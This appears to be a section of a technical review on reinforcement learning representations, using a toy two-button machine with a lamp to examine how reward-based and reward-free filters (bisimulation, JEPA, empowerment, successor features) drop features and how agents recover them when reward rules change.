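These figures assume that the predictors have already learned the new payouts. Having to learn them adds a few rounds. A simple predictor could count wins and losses from the change onwards, initially treating every payout probability as equally likely. It would reach odds of 1,000 to 1 after about 22 rounds with the lamp alone and the old habit, or about 30 with random presses and all eight combinations of shape, lamp and button. A neural predictor would probably need more, because it would have to find the lamp among everything else in the branch.

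In TIA, continued training would also weaken the alarm. When the predictor starts to use the lamp, the adversarial loss trains the distractor model to stop representing it. The alarm could then stop even if the task model had not yet recovered the lamp. Monitoring a frozen copy of the distractor model would avoid this.

A denoised MDP needs a different test, because its uncontrollable part y is allowed to predict reward. Under the old habit, the test would be whether retraining changes the reward that the model attributes to the lamp. Before retraining, the lamp changing from green to red made no difference to that part of the reward. Afterward, it would lower it by 0.8.

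An alarm does not always mean that the agent should act differently. If a red lamp added 0.2 to every reward, the distractor branch would predict reward, but the best button would stay the same. The agent would have to check whether the lamp changes the difference between the buttons' rewards. A literature search found no published test of the distractor branch as an alarm for changed rules, so its usefulness for this purpose is an inference.

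### How quickly do agents adapt?

Several experiments measure how quickly agents recover from a sudden change, although most do not begin with a feature the agent has discarded. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduces WorldCloner, an agent whose world model consists of explicit rules. Each rule consists of conditions, an action and its effect, such as a door opening when the agent tries to unlock it with a yellow key.

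WorldCloner compares the result of each action with its rules. It can broaden a rule that also works in a new situation, split a rule that fails, or add a new one. This lets it correct the model after one observation. When the same rule fails twice in a row, the agent resumes training its neural policy on a mix of 60% real experience and 40% experience imagined with the rules.

Balloch and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds against DreamerV2 and PPO, which has no world model. The table shows the average number of steps each agent needed to reach 95% of its final performance after a change, over three runs:

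| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 adapted fastest to the new key, but it needed 382 million policy updates, compared with 1.6 million for WorldCloner. DreamerV2 trains its policy only on imagined experience and runs hundreds of policy updates for each update of its world model.

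WorldCloner had not discarded the features that changed, because its rules use symbols that include the colour of each key, the type of each object and whether a door is locked. DreamerV2 also had no task filter, and training it to reconstruct images encouraged it to keep information about the lava and the keys.

The change from safe to deadly lava comes closest to a relevance change, because the agents could previously treat lava like ordinary floor. PPO was the most likely to represent the two in the same way, since it learns only to act and to estimate value, and it took about twice as long as the others to adapt. But PPO was also the slowest to adapt to the new key, whose colour had always mattered. Balloch and colleagues did not measure what PPO's network stored, so their results don't show whether a discarded feature caused the delay.

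When deadly lava became safe, it opened a shortcut that DreamerV2 did not find in 2.5 million more steps. The old route still worked, so the agent kept using it. Its world model continued to predict that lava was deadly, and its policy learned only from the model's predictions. This was a silent change, and the agent missed it even though its world model had not discarded the lava. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut only after more than 25,000 steps, when small variations in their behaviour took them across the lava.

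WorldCloner's speed also depends on a predictable world, and the grid worlds in its experiments were deterministic. If chance alone broke a rule one time in ten, two failures in a row would occur about once every 110 uses, and each pair would raise a false alarm. The experiments also kept the reward function fixed, so they did not test a reversal like the lamp's.

The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* compares PPO with ten versions that add different exploration methods. These are the average numbers of steps, in millions, that four of them needed to adapt:

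| Method | New key | Lava becomes deadly | Walker's thigh becomes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

NoisyNets adds noise to the network's weights, and RE3 encourages the agent to visit a wide range of states. ICM rewards the agent for surprising changes that result from its own actions. The thesis suggests that ICM may therefore steer the agent away from changes it did not cause. This would be a handicap with the lamp, because no press affects the lamp's colour.

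The averages leave out runs that never recovered, so they overstate how reliable the methods are. For example, when deadly lava became safe, NoisyNets did not consistently find the shortcut, although its successful runs averaged 75,800 steps. None of these agents used a task filter, and the comparison does not show whether any network had dropped the feature that changed.

### Does the learning objective affect transfer?

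An agent without an explicit filter can still merge situations as it learns. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared the internal representations of DQN, which learns the value of each action, and PPO, which learns the policy directly. They measured how similarly each network represented different locations in a maze with six successive left-or-right choices.

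PPO gave similar representations to locations that required the same action. DQN gave similar representations to locations that played the same role once the actions were relabelled, such as mirror-image junctions. This grouping is called an MDP homomorphism. In the two-button machine, a homomorphism would group squares with circles, because swapping the buttons turns one into the other, whereas bisimulation treats them as different.

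DQN also learns from older data than PPO, which could have explained the difference. Halvagal and colleagues therefore tested SARSA, which learns values but uses data from its current policy, as PPO does. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective matters more than the source of the data.

Halvagal and colleagues then trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps and moved them to another, replacing the output layers. In the six pairings of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, DQN scored higher than an agent without the earlier training in five cases, and PPO did so in one. Some differences were tiny, each result came from only three runs, and DQN's score on Pong halved after training on Space Invaders. They claim only a correlation between the type of representation and transfer.

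These experiments did not test the recovery of a discarded feature. The two games differed in their images, actions and rewards, and nobody identified a feature that the network had dropped while learning the first game. Under the machine's old rule, the lamp's red and green squares have the same best action and the same value for each button, so neither the DQN nor the PPO objective requires the network to distinguish them.

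The Atari results show that leaving an encoder trainable does not ensure that it will adapt well. When Halvagal and colleagues extended training on the first game to 200 million steps, earlier experience no longer helped and sometimes did harm. They suspect a loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. An agent trained for a long time under the old rule could recover slowly even with an unfrozen encoder, good images and new rewards.

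### An abstraction that can split again

A tree-based method does recover distinctions it had previously merged. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, divided a map into square regions and made the agent use the same mix of actions throughout each region. The agent can split a region into four smaller ones or merge them again. It keeps value estimates for each region and for the four parts it could become, and it splits the region if

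(best action value in any part) − (best action value in the whole region) ≥ 3(1 − γ)λ

Here λ is the penalty for each region, and the 3 appears because splitting one region into four adds three regions. A higher penalty produces a coarser map.

In one test, Guan and colleagues moved the goal to the opposite corner of a 16 × 16 grid and reset the agent's learned values but kept its map. The agent then split the regions near the new goal and merged others that no longer needed as much detail. On randomly generated grids and a larger Martian terrain, agents that reused an old map learned faster than those that started from scratch. Some areas around the old goal remained too finely divided because the agent's exploration favoured the detailed movements it had learned there.

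Before the goal moved, locations inside a merged region shared one representation, so the agent recovered a distinction that its policy had ignored. It could do this because it still received its exact location at every step and used that location to update the estimates for the smaller parts. It did not have to retrain an image encoder that had lost the information.

The same idea would work on the two-button machine if the agent could still read the lamp. After the change, the best button for all squares gives an average reward of 0.5. If the agent divides squares by colour, the left button gives 0.9 on green squares, a gain of 0.4 that appears even if the agent keeps its old habit. But the rule could also split squares unnecessarily. If red had added 0.2 to every reward before the change, the best average reward would have been 1.1 on red squares and 1.0 on all squares, even though the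 same button was best for both colours.

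## Do filters that do not use reward avoid the problem?

Bisimulation encoders and split world models set the lamp aside because it does not affect reward under the old rule. A filter that never uses reward cannot exclude the lamp for that reason, and a new reward rule by itself cannot alter what the filter keeps. But the filter needs some other criterion, which may also exclude the lamp. One family of filters keeps what helps to predict the future, and another keeps what the agent's actions affect. In the two-button machine, a coin flip sets the lamp's colour each round and no press influences it, so the lamp meets neither criterion before or after the reward rule changes. The shape also meets neither criterion, although the agent needs it under both rules.

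### Joint-embedding prediction

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains an encoder f together with a predictor T. The encoder turns each observation o into a latent state. From the current latent state and, in many versions, the agent's action a, the predictor estimates the next latent state. Training reduces the error of that estimate:

loss = ‖T(f(oₜ), aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖²

The model never reconstructs the image, so it does not have to store detail that it cannot predict. However, an encoder that gave every observation the same latent state would have a loss of zero. Designers prevent this collapse with additional loss terms, such as one that requires each coordinate of the latent state to vary between observations.

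Suppose one coordinate stores the lamp as +1 for green and −1 for red, and the lamp keeps its colour from one round to the next with probability p. The best prediction is 2p − 1 times the current value, which leaves an average squared error of

1 − (2p − 1)²

For the machine's lamp, p is 0.5 and the error is 1, so the prediction is useless. For a lamp that switches colour in 1% of rounds, the error is only 0.04. An encoder can therefore meet the variation requirement with less error by storing something predictable, such as a slowly moving shadow. Nothing in the machine is predictable, so a code with one coordinate would have to store a coin flip, but the loss does not favour the shape over the lamp.

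### A decisive feature that cannot be predicted

Pendharkar's experiment isolates this problem with a random bit in the corner of an image. It varies whether actions control the bit and whether the bit determines the reward, which gives the same four combinations as RoboDesk. It also varies the probability that an uncontrollable bit repeats at the next step, from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1 (no change). A relevant bit determines the reward at every repeat probability, so if an encoder drops it at 0.5, irrelevance cannot be the reason.

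The main images are 12 × 12 pixels. The bit fills a 3 × 3 patch, and the background is a moving pattern that the model can predict exactly. Pendharkar trains the same encoder with each of six objectives, then tests whether a linear probe can read the bit from the latent state. The table shows the probe's accuracy, averaged over three seeds, at a repeat probability of 0.5. Chance accuracy is 0.5, and Pendharkar counts the bit as retained if accuracy is at least 0.75.

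| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA, predictor given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with a controllability objective | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
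| JEPA with reward prediction | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Inverse dynamics infers the action from successive latent states. Its accuracy in the last column is 1.00 because the agent in that test usually chose the action that matched the bit, so the actions revealed the bit. With random actions, the accuracy fell to 0.52.

The lamp belongs in the third column before the change and in the fourth afterwards. JEPA with reward prediction scores well in the fourth column but no better than chance in the third. At the moment of the change, an agent with this filter would have no more information about the lamp than one with a plain JEPA. Its advantage would come later, because the new rewards would train its encoder to store the lamp. Only reconstruction scored 1.00 in both columns, because it kept everything.

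The two controllable columns show that unpredictability isn't the whole explanation. A controllable bit switches in response to the action, so a predictor that receives the action could predict it perfectly. In the introduction, Pendharkar expects every objective to keep a bit that is both controllable and relevant, but this version of JEPA dropped it. A prediction loss doesn't require the encoder to keep every predictable feature, and the background may have supplied enough of them. The controllability objective's 0.67 is unstable, because one seed reached 1.00 while the others stayed near chance.

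Larger latent states did not solve the problem. As the number of dimensions grew from 16 to 1,024, JEPA's accuracy on the uncontrollable, relevant bit rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. The encoder had not collapsed, since its latent states still varied in many directions. JEPA did better when the bit was predictable. In a second environment with 32 × 32 images, its accuracy was 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was a coin flip.

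Reward prediction needed few labels. With rewards on 1% of the 20,000 training transitions (200 rewards), the probe's accuracy was 0.72. At 2% (400 rewards), it was 0.77, just above the retention threshold, and at 5% (1,000 rewards) it was 1.00. The machine would probably need more labels, because its reward is misleading one time in ten, whereas the reward in this task is deterministic.

Pendharkar also compares the JEPA encoder with what bisimulation would require, and gives the on-policy distance between the bit's two values as 1. That figure is consistent with comparing the same action in both states, but under random actions the on-policy distance is 0, as it is for the lamp.

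All these environments are small and synthetic, and Pendharkar makes no claim about large pretrained models. The more important limit for this report is that each encoder trained from scratch on a bit whose relevance never changed, so the experiment does not show whether 400 rewards would be enough for an encoder that had spent a long time learning to ignore the bit.

### Features that are too easy to predict

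A JEPA can also keep too much irrelevant information. A static background is easy to predict, so the encoder can reduce its loss by storing the background. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) targets this weakness. It starts from DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the output of the large pretrained image encoder DINOv2. DINO-WM plans by searching for actions that bring its predicted latent state close to that of a goal image.

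They leave DINOv2 unchanged and train a small encoder on top of it, which reduces each of 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32. For two latent states w and w′ with actions a and a′, training pushes the distance between them towards the distance between their predicted successors:

‖w − w′‖ ≈ γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖

This is a bisimulation distance without its reward term. Toso and colleagues leave out the reward so that the model can be used for goals chosen after training. Another loss prevents collapse by keeping the latent states spread out. It excludes the direction in which they vary most, because in the maze task that direction mostly reflected the background.

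They tested the model with new backgrounds and moving distractors, using 50 pairs of start and goal for each condition. These success rates include averages over five such conditions, calculated from the reported declines:

| Task and model | Familiar background | Average over altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: DINO-WM | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Maze: DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 0.82 | 0.76 |
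| Maze: JEPA-Bisim | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Pushing a block, 1,000 training samples: DINO-WM | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pushing a block, 1,000 training samples: JEPA-Bisim | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The difference of 0.02 between DINO-WM and JEPA-Bisim in the familiar maze amounts to a single trial. On the block task, JEPA-Bisim's robustness came with a larger loss of performance in the familiar scene.

None of the altered scenes changed which features mattered. If the lamp reversed the buttons, every term in the JEPA-Bisim loss would stay the same, because the lamp would still have no effect on what the agent sees next. A code without the lamp also could not represent some goals. If the goal image showed a green lamp, the planner would treat a scene with a red lamp as equally good.

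The exception in the spreading loss carries a similar risk. If room lighting caused most of the variation, the encoder could drop the lighting, and a later task might depend on it. Toso and colleagues support omitting the reward by showing that a reward predictor's error quickly fell almost to zero in the maze. This suggests that the latent state already contained what that reward depended on, but it doesn't show the same for a reward that depends on the lamp.

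### Controllability and empowerment

Controllability objectives start from what the agent can do. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study one called empowerment. The agent has a set of skills, each of which is a complete policy. Empowerment is high if an observer who sees the starting state and a later state can tell which skill the agent used:

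E(s₀) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Here Z is the skill, S⁺ is a later state, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over ways of choosing skills. In practice, a network called a discriminator learns to guess the skill. It encodes the starting state in a forward representation, which captures what the agent can bring about from there. It encodes the later state in a backward representation, which captures how the agent could have reached it.

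Bastankhah and colleagues divide the world into three parts:

- y, which actions affect, such as a robot's position
- w, which actions do not affect but which influences y, such as ice on the ground
- e, which actions do not affect and which has no influence on y, such as a distant cloud

They prove that, if the policies and representations contain no unnecessary information, both representations ignore e. Under further conditions, including that y and w evolve deterministically, the backward representation distinguishes every combination of y and w. It is then sufficient for any reward that depends only on y and w, including rewards not yet specified.

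That is their case against reward-based filters for an agent whose task may change. They consider bisimulation well suited to a specific known reward, but less suited to training before the reward is known. As an illustration, they trained Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) in a two-dimensional maze. The encoder was much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate when the reward depended only on the horizontal one than when it depended on both. This is a measured example of a filter discarding information that an agent would need under another reward, although they did not then change the reward for the trained agent.

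In the same maze, DBC did not behave as the theory behind it predicts. The encoder ignored random noise that was new at every step, but it stored noise that changed gradually, because its dynamics model could predict that noise. A practical bisimulation encoder might therefore keep information about a slowly changing lamp by accident.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the empowerment representation by adding noise to a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera. The representation varied at least about 1,000 times more with the real state than with the noise. Agents that learned a reward on top of the frozen representation did much better than agents that used the noisy observations directly, but those rewards depended on features the representation was designed to keep.

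*Action-bisimulation* also learns from control, but without training a set of skills. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) starts with inverse dynamics, which captures only immediate effects, so it can represent a wall when the agent is about to hit it but not from several steps away. The method therefore replaces the reward gap in the bisimulation metric with the distance between two inverse-dynamics codes, so that effects several steps ahead also count. It trains on random actions without rewards, and it sped up learning in several navigation tasks.

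### The lamp under a controllability objective

The lamp belongs to e under both rules, because actions don't affect it and it doesn't influence anything they affect. A reward that depends on it falls outside the guarantee of Bastankhah and colleagues. In the machine as defined, no press affects any later state, so every skill leads to the same future and empowerment is zero. A representation with no unnecessary information would give all four combinations of shape and lamp the same code. The method of Rudolph and colleagues would also give them the same code, because a random press can't be inferred from the next round.

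The outcome changes if the agent can see its payout, for example as a coin in a tray at the start of the next round, because the agent can partly control whether the coin appears. Suppose it has one skill for winning the coin and another for avoiding it. Under the old rule, an agent that sees the shape can make the coin appear with probability 0.9 or 0.1, so its empowerment over one round is 0.37 nats. After the change, an agent that sees only the shape gets the coin half the time with either skill, so its empowerment falls to 0. It can return to 0.37 only if the policy uses the lamp. A visible payout could therefore give the agent a reason to recover the lamp even though the objective contains no reward.

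Both representations would still omit the lamp. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that two states have the same forward representation if they differ only in which action produces which result. Their example is a game in which the buttons for jumping and crouching swap places, and they consider the shared representation an advantage because the skills stay the same. A red lamp swaps the machine's buttons in the same way, so the forward representation would merge red with green, and squares with circles. The backward representation would contain only the coin, because the new shape and lamp carry no information about how the agent got there. The policy would contain information about the lamp, but a new agent trained on the frozen representations would average 0.5.

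A filter based on controllability does better when the dynamics change. If fallen leaves start to make the road slippery, for example, they move from e to w. An encoder that had dropped the leaves would have to learn to represent them again, but it could do so from the car's movements without waiting for a reward.

### Training on several rewards

Both reward-free criteria can exclude the lamp, so an alternative is to use more rewards. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) provides a way to estimate how much this would help. The three questions are whether any training signal can identify a feature (reachability), whether the feature can be recovered from the trained latent state (admission), and which training signal or path put it there (assignment).

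The main experiment used a world model similar to DreamerV3 and images that combined four slowly changing hidden coordinates with a highly variable distractor. A linear probe could read the coordinates from the images. Vakalis trained the model to predict different combinations of the coordinates and counted how many directions a probe could recover from its latent state.

What mattered was the number of independent targets, which Vakalis calls the supervision rank. If L contains the hidden coordinates, Σ is their covariance matrix, and the columns of U define the targets Y = UᵀL, then

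supervision rank = rank(UᵀΣU)

Two targets that are multiples of each other count as one. When the model's value predictor had to predict these targets, the averages over three seeds were:

| Independent targets | Directions recovered | Variation in all four coordinates explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 4 | 55% |

In a matching experiment with a separate prediction head, giving more weight to a single target did not add a direction, and shuffling the targets removed the effect. The count is less exact in individual runs. With two targets, one seed had an extra coordinate that passed the threshold under some ways of setting it. Vakalis limits the rule to linear targets because a single nonlinear reward can depend on several directions.

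For the machine, let S be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let L now be +1 for green and −1 for red. The expected advantage of pressing left instead of right is 0.8·S under the old rule and 0.8·S·L under the new one. Suppose an agent trains on several rules before the change, and its code keeps only what those rules require. Its best average pay after the change, once it has learned the new rule, would be:

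| Rules used in training | Independent targets | Code contains | Best average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape decides, at normal pay, at double pay and with the buttons swapped | 1 | S | 0.5 |
| Shape decides in one task, lamp in another | 2 | S and L | 0.9 |
| Shape decides in one task, a red lamp reverses the buttons in another | 2 | S and S·L | 0.9 |

A single task that uses the lamp protects the agent, even if that task's rule differs from the one that later applies, whereas a thousand variations on the shape rule would leave the agent as vulnerable as one would. In the second row, the policy must multiply S by L to find the correct button, which a neural network can learn to do. But with linear targets, ten independent tasks cover at most ten directions, however many features the world contains.

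Additional rewards are unnecessary if reconstruction already supplies the features. In another environment, Vakalis made all four coordinates clearly visible in every observation. Every model represented all four, whether it was trained with reconstruction alone, with one reward target or with the full set. The agent with one reward target earned at least 90% as much reward as the agent with the full set.

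A model can also leave out a feature that is useful for prediction. In an exploratory test, a hidden number determined how strongly successive values of one signal were related. A simple regression on pairs of frames could estimate the number well, but a model trained to predict the next observation did not store it. Storing it would have reduced the total prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the number itself as a training target, one of two runs learned it, while the other memorised its training episodes until the target received ten times as much weight.

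The results on assignment make it harder to predict where a feature will end up. Vakalis gave a model two sources for the same variable, one visible in single frames and one that required comparing observations over time. Either was sufficient by itself. The model was expected to rely on the source whose removal raised the training loss more, but it relied on the single frames in both settings, even when removing the temporal source raised the loss more. In a related experiment near the threshold for learning from the temporal source, only nine of 20 identically configured runs learned the variable.

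The same doubt applies to calculations about where task informed abstractions or a denoised MDP would store information about the lamp. They show which arrangement has the lowest loss, but not which one training will produce. Two agents with the same design and data could differ in whether they have that information stored when the rule changes.

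## How much should an agent keep when it cannot know what will matter?

An agent that keeps more features is ready for more changes of rule, but it also has more to learn and is easier to distract. On average, dropping a feature pays if

saving per round > (chance of a relevance change per round) × (loss per round) × (rounds until recovery)

In the two-button machine, an agent whose model ignores the lamp loses 0.4 per round after the change. Suppose such a change comes once in 10,000 rounds. An agent that starts recording ignored features only after an alarm needs about 45 rounds to identify the lamp, so its average loss from dropping the lamp is 0.0001 × 0.4 × 45, or about 0.002 per round. If a neural encoder needs 1,000 rounds to recover, the average loss is 0.04 per round. Recovery time therefore matters as much as the choice of what to drop, because halving either the recovery time or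 the chance that a dropped feature will matter halves the average loss.

### Where the comparison fails

The formula assumes that recovery is short compared with the time between changes. For the agent whose stored old rewards delay recovery by 50,000 rounds, it gives a cost of 2 per round, five times the most the agent can lose. If the next change comes only after the agent has recovered, a better estimate is

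cost per round = loss per round × pD / (1 + pD)

where p is the chance of a change per round and D is the delay. The cost is then 0.33 for a delay of 50,000 rounds and 0.036 for a delay of 1,000. An agent with a frozen shape-only encoder never recovers, so it loses the full 0.4 for as long as the new rule lasts.

The delay should also include only the extra rounds that result from dropping the feature, because an agent that kept the lamp would still have to learn the new rule. Suppose an agent learns the correct button separately for every combination of features. It needs about four tries per combination to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. With the shape and k spare two-valued features, it needs at least

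4 × 2^(k+1) rounds

That is 16 rounds with one spare feature, 32 with two and 512 with six. A statistical search needs about 31 rounds to pick the lamp out of 1,000 stored features, so this agent gains nothing by keeping more than one spare feature. If the alternative is 1,000 rounds of retraining, it gains by keeping up to six, provided the lamp is among them. A network that generalises across combinations would need fewer extra rounds for each spare feature.

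The agent also doesn't know which feature to keep. If 1,000 ignored features are equally likely to be the next to matter, the lamp has a one in 10 million chance per round of being that feature. Dropping the lamp then loses an average of about 0.000002 per round with a 45-round delay, and keeping it removes only a thousandth of the total risk. Keeping a few extra features makes sense if the designer has a reason to suspect those features. Otherwise the agent must keep many of them using few resources or recover quickly.

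Finally, an average is a poor guide when a loss is irreversible. A driver who ignores the leaves on a slippery road may crash in the first skid, before learning anything from it.

### How much does filtering save?

Ignoring a feature gains almost nothing on the machine, since an agent that sees both shape and lamp still earns 0.9 under the old rule once it has learned that rule. It helps more in worlds full of distractions. With video behind simulated robots, denoised MDPs beat Dreamer by 37% of the maximum return, but with plain backgrounds they fell about 5% short of Dreamer. The same filter can therefore gain enough reward in one setting to make up for a long recovery, yet reduce reward in another even if the rules never change.

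It is also hard to tell which part of a method produces the saving. Luo and colleagues measured filtering directly with what they call the denoising factor. They compared the code of each observation with the code of another that had the same task state but different noise, and with the code of a randomly drawn observation. If Pos is the average distance in the first comparison and Neg the average distance in the second, then

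denoising factor = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Under the machine's old rule, a code that keeps only shape scores 1, the score of a perfect filter. A code with one coordinate for shape and one for lamp, equally scaled, scores only about 0.26, even though it would let the agent adapt when the rule changes.

Luo and colleagues also tested layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's outputs to a common mean and spread. They added it to the encoders for six control tasks in which the agent receives numbers instead of images. Averaged over the six tasks, the returns were:

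| Method | Trains on a behavioural metric | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with limited latent size | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR's results without layer normalisation are weaker evidence for metric learning than they seem, because SimSR already includes a normalisation step. DeepMDP, which uses no metric, matches SimSR once it has one too. SimSR also depended on a self-prediction loss, which trains the encoder to predict its own next latent state.

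An encoder trained on the metric loss alone filtered out less noise than one trained by self-prediction, and adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't help. Self-prediction doesn't train an encoder to keep information about the lamp either, because storing the result of a coin flip doesn't reduce the self-prediction loss.

The type of distraction also matters. For agents that learn from images, fresh random noise in every background pixel was the hardest condition. When Luo and colleagues tested agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training, all methods struggled with new still images, but even SAC lost little performance with new grayscale videos.

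*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022), however, proposes a bisimulation metric that an agent can estimate without bias in continuous worlds. It reports a meaningful improvement over earlier methods on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of control tasks with visual distractions, even when data augmentation is also used. Luo and colleagues did not include this metric in their comparison, so a better estimate of the distance may still help.

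### Do small representations transfer better?

Supporters of strong filtering also argue that a small representation makes new tasks easier to learn. The evidence for this comes from tasks that share a structure.

Lehnert, Littman and Frank, in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compare two ways of choosing a state abstraction. A reward-maximising abstraction φ needs to preserve only enough to earn the most reward. A reward-predictive one must preserve the expected rewards of every sequence of actions:

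E[(R₁, …, Rₜ) | s, a₁, …, aₜ] = E[(R₁, …, Rₜ) | φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ]

Their example is a 3 × 3 grid where the agent earns a reward by moving from the centre column into the right one. The reward-predictive abstraction keeps the column and drops the row. The reward-maximising one can merge all nine squares, because moving right is always a good choice. In a second task, a different column gives the reward and a barrier stands elsewhere. The agent must now know its column to decide whether to go left or right, so only the reward-predictive abstraction still works.

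To test this more widely, Lehnert and colleagues went through every possible way of grouping nine states. They scored each grouping on one task, either by the reward it earned or by how well it predicted rewards, and then tried the top 5% on the other tasks. The groupings chosen for prediction earned more on average in all three sets of tasks:

- column worlds like the example
- 100 randomly generated tasks that all fit the same hidden grouping
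- grid worlds with different goals and walls, where any grouping loses some information

In the third set, the advantage shrank when the groupings were limited to three states. Some groupings with six or seven states still allowed nearly optimal behaviour, but keeping all nine states separate was always sufficient.

In the column example, a dropped feature starts to matter only for the reward-maximising abstraction. The column did not affect the best action in the first task but did in the second, so an agent that had dropped it could not learn the new policy. The reward-predictive abstraction dropped the row, which stayed irrelevant. Lehnert and colleagues say that their column abstraction would not be useful in tasks arranged in rows. A reward-predictive abstraction learned under the machine's old rule would likewise drop the lamp, and the agent would average 0.5 after the change.

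Lehnert and colleagues also consider an agent that keeps a collection of abstractions. Before looking at a new task, the agent gives each one a probability proportional to the number of earlier tasks it suited. It reserves a probability of α/(n + α) for a new abstraction, where n is the number of earlier tasks. It then weights these probabilities by how well each abstraction fits the task. With α equal to 1 and 20 earlier tasks under the shape rule, a new abstraction starts with a probability of about 5%. The agent could therefore add a code for the combination of shape and lamp and keep its old shape code for later. In the first tests, however, a signal marked each new task, and the agent knew all of the task's transitions and rewards. They report that reward prediction kept its advantage when the agent had to learn the transitions and rewards. The agent could compare abstractions because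 it still had access to the original nine states.

A more recent argument for small representations is that they help an agent generalize to larger versions of the same task. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves on an endless grid and observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal or farther away. They computed a table that lists good actions for each recent history, using starting points within three steps of the goal, and then tested it from 50 steps away.

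Histories of four steps worked best. With only one or two steps, the agent could not tell which direction to take. With more than four, it often met histories that were missing from the table and had to act at random. Mustakim and Lehnert derive a bound on the agent's loss that contains the same trade-off. One term falls as the number of abstract states N grows, because fewer different situations share a state. Another, which reflects the states the agent has not learned about, grows with N:

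(N − 1) / (T + N − 1)

Here T is the number of training steps. With 1,000 steps, this term is about 0.01 for 11 abstract states and 0.5 for 1,001. The bound assumes that every pattern of visits to the abstract states is equally likely before the experiment.

In a second example, the agent sees a sign pointing left or right and then walks along a blank corridor to the goal. An agent that remembers only the sign succeeds however long the corridor is, but one that matches its whole history against past walks soon acts at random, because it has never seen a walk that long.

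These tests change only the starting position, while the rewards, transitions and observations stay the same, so the agent can still safely ignore distance from the start in the longer corridor. Mustakim and Lehnert note that an agent trained only with signs pointing right would not know what to do with one pointing left. Their results support dropping details that will remain irrelevant, but do not show how to recognise those details in advance.

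Their measure of error weights each mistake in the abstraction by how often a policy visits the state where it occurs. In one of their examples, a policy always walks away from the only reward, so the abstraction can merge the whole world into a single state with no measured error. An abstraction fitted this way could easily miss a silent change.

### The case for keeping more

Successor features keep what the agent knows about the future separate from what it is paid for. Lehnert and colleagues define them as the expected discounted total of future features:

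ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

An action's successor features are the expected discounted sums of the features an agent will encounter if it takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of its successor features. When the reward rule changes, the agent can keep its successor features and learn new weights.

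For the machine, let S and L again stand for the shape (+1 for a square) and the lamp (+1 for green), and let B be +1 for left and −1 for right. The expected reward is

before the change: 0.5 + 0.4·S·B

after the change: 0.5 + 0.4·S·L·B

An agent whose features include both products only has to move the weight of 0.4 from the first to the second. If its features leave out the lamp, no set of weights can express the new rule. Successor features therefore make a stored feature quicker to use, but someone or something must still decide which features to store. Combining the shape and button with each of 1,000 other features gives 1,000 products, which is manageable, but combining them with every pair of those features gives 499,500.

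Successor features also help less when the dynamics change. Lehnert and colleagues point out that these features depend on both the transitions and the policy, so the agent must relearn them if either changes. This makes no difference in the machine, where a press has no later effect, but a driver on a newly slippery road would have to relearn what follows each turn of the wheel.

An agent can also keep more information by training on a family of rewards. The experiments on supervision rank showed that how much this helps depends on how many independent directions the rewards cover, so an agent trained on many similar rewards may still ignore the lamp.

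Meinert and colleagues make a broader argument about continual learners, agents that keep learning throughout a single long life. Such an agent cannot know in advance all its future objectives or the knowledge they will require. One of the ten properties they consider desirable is therefore that the agent learns reusable knowledge and skills without relying on the reward that later makes them useful. It should then be able to apply them within the same life, without being told that it has a new task.

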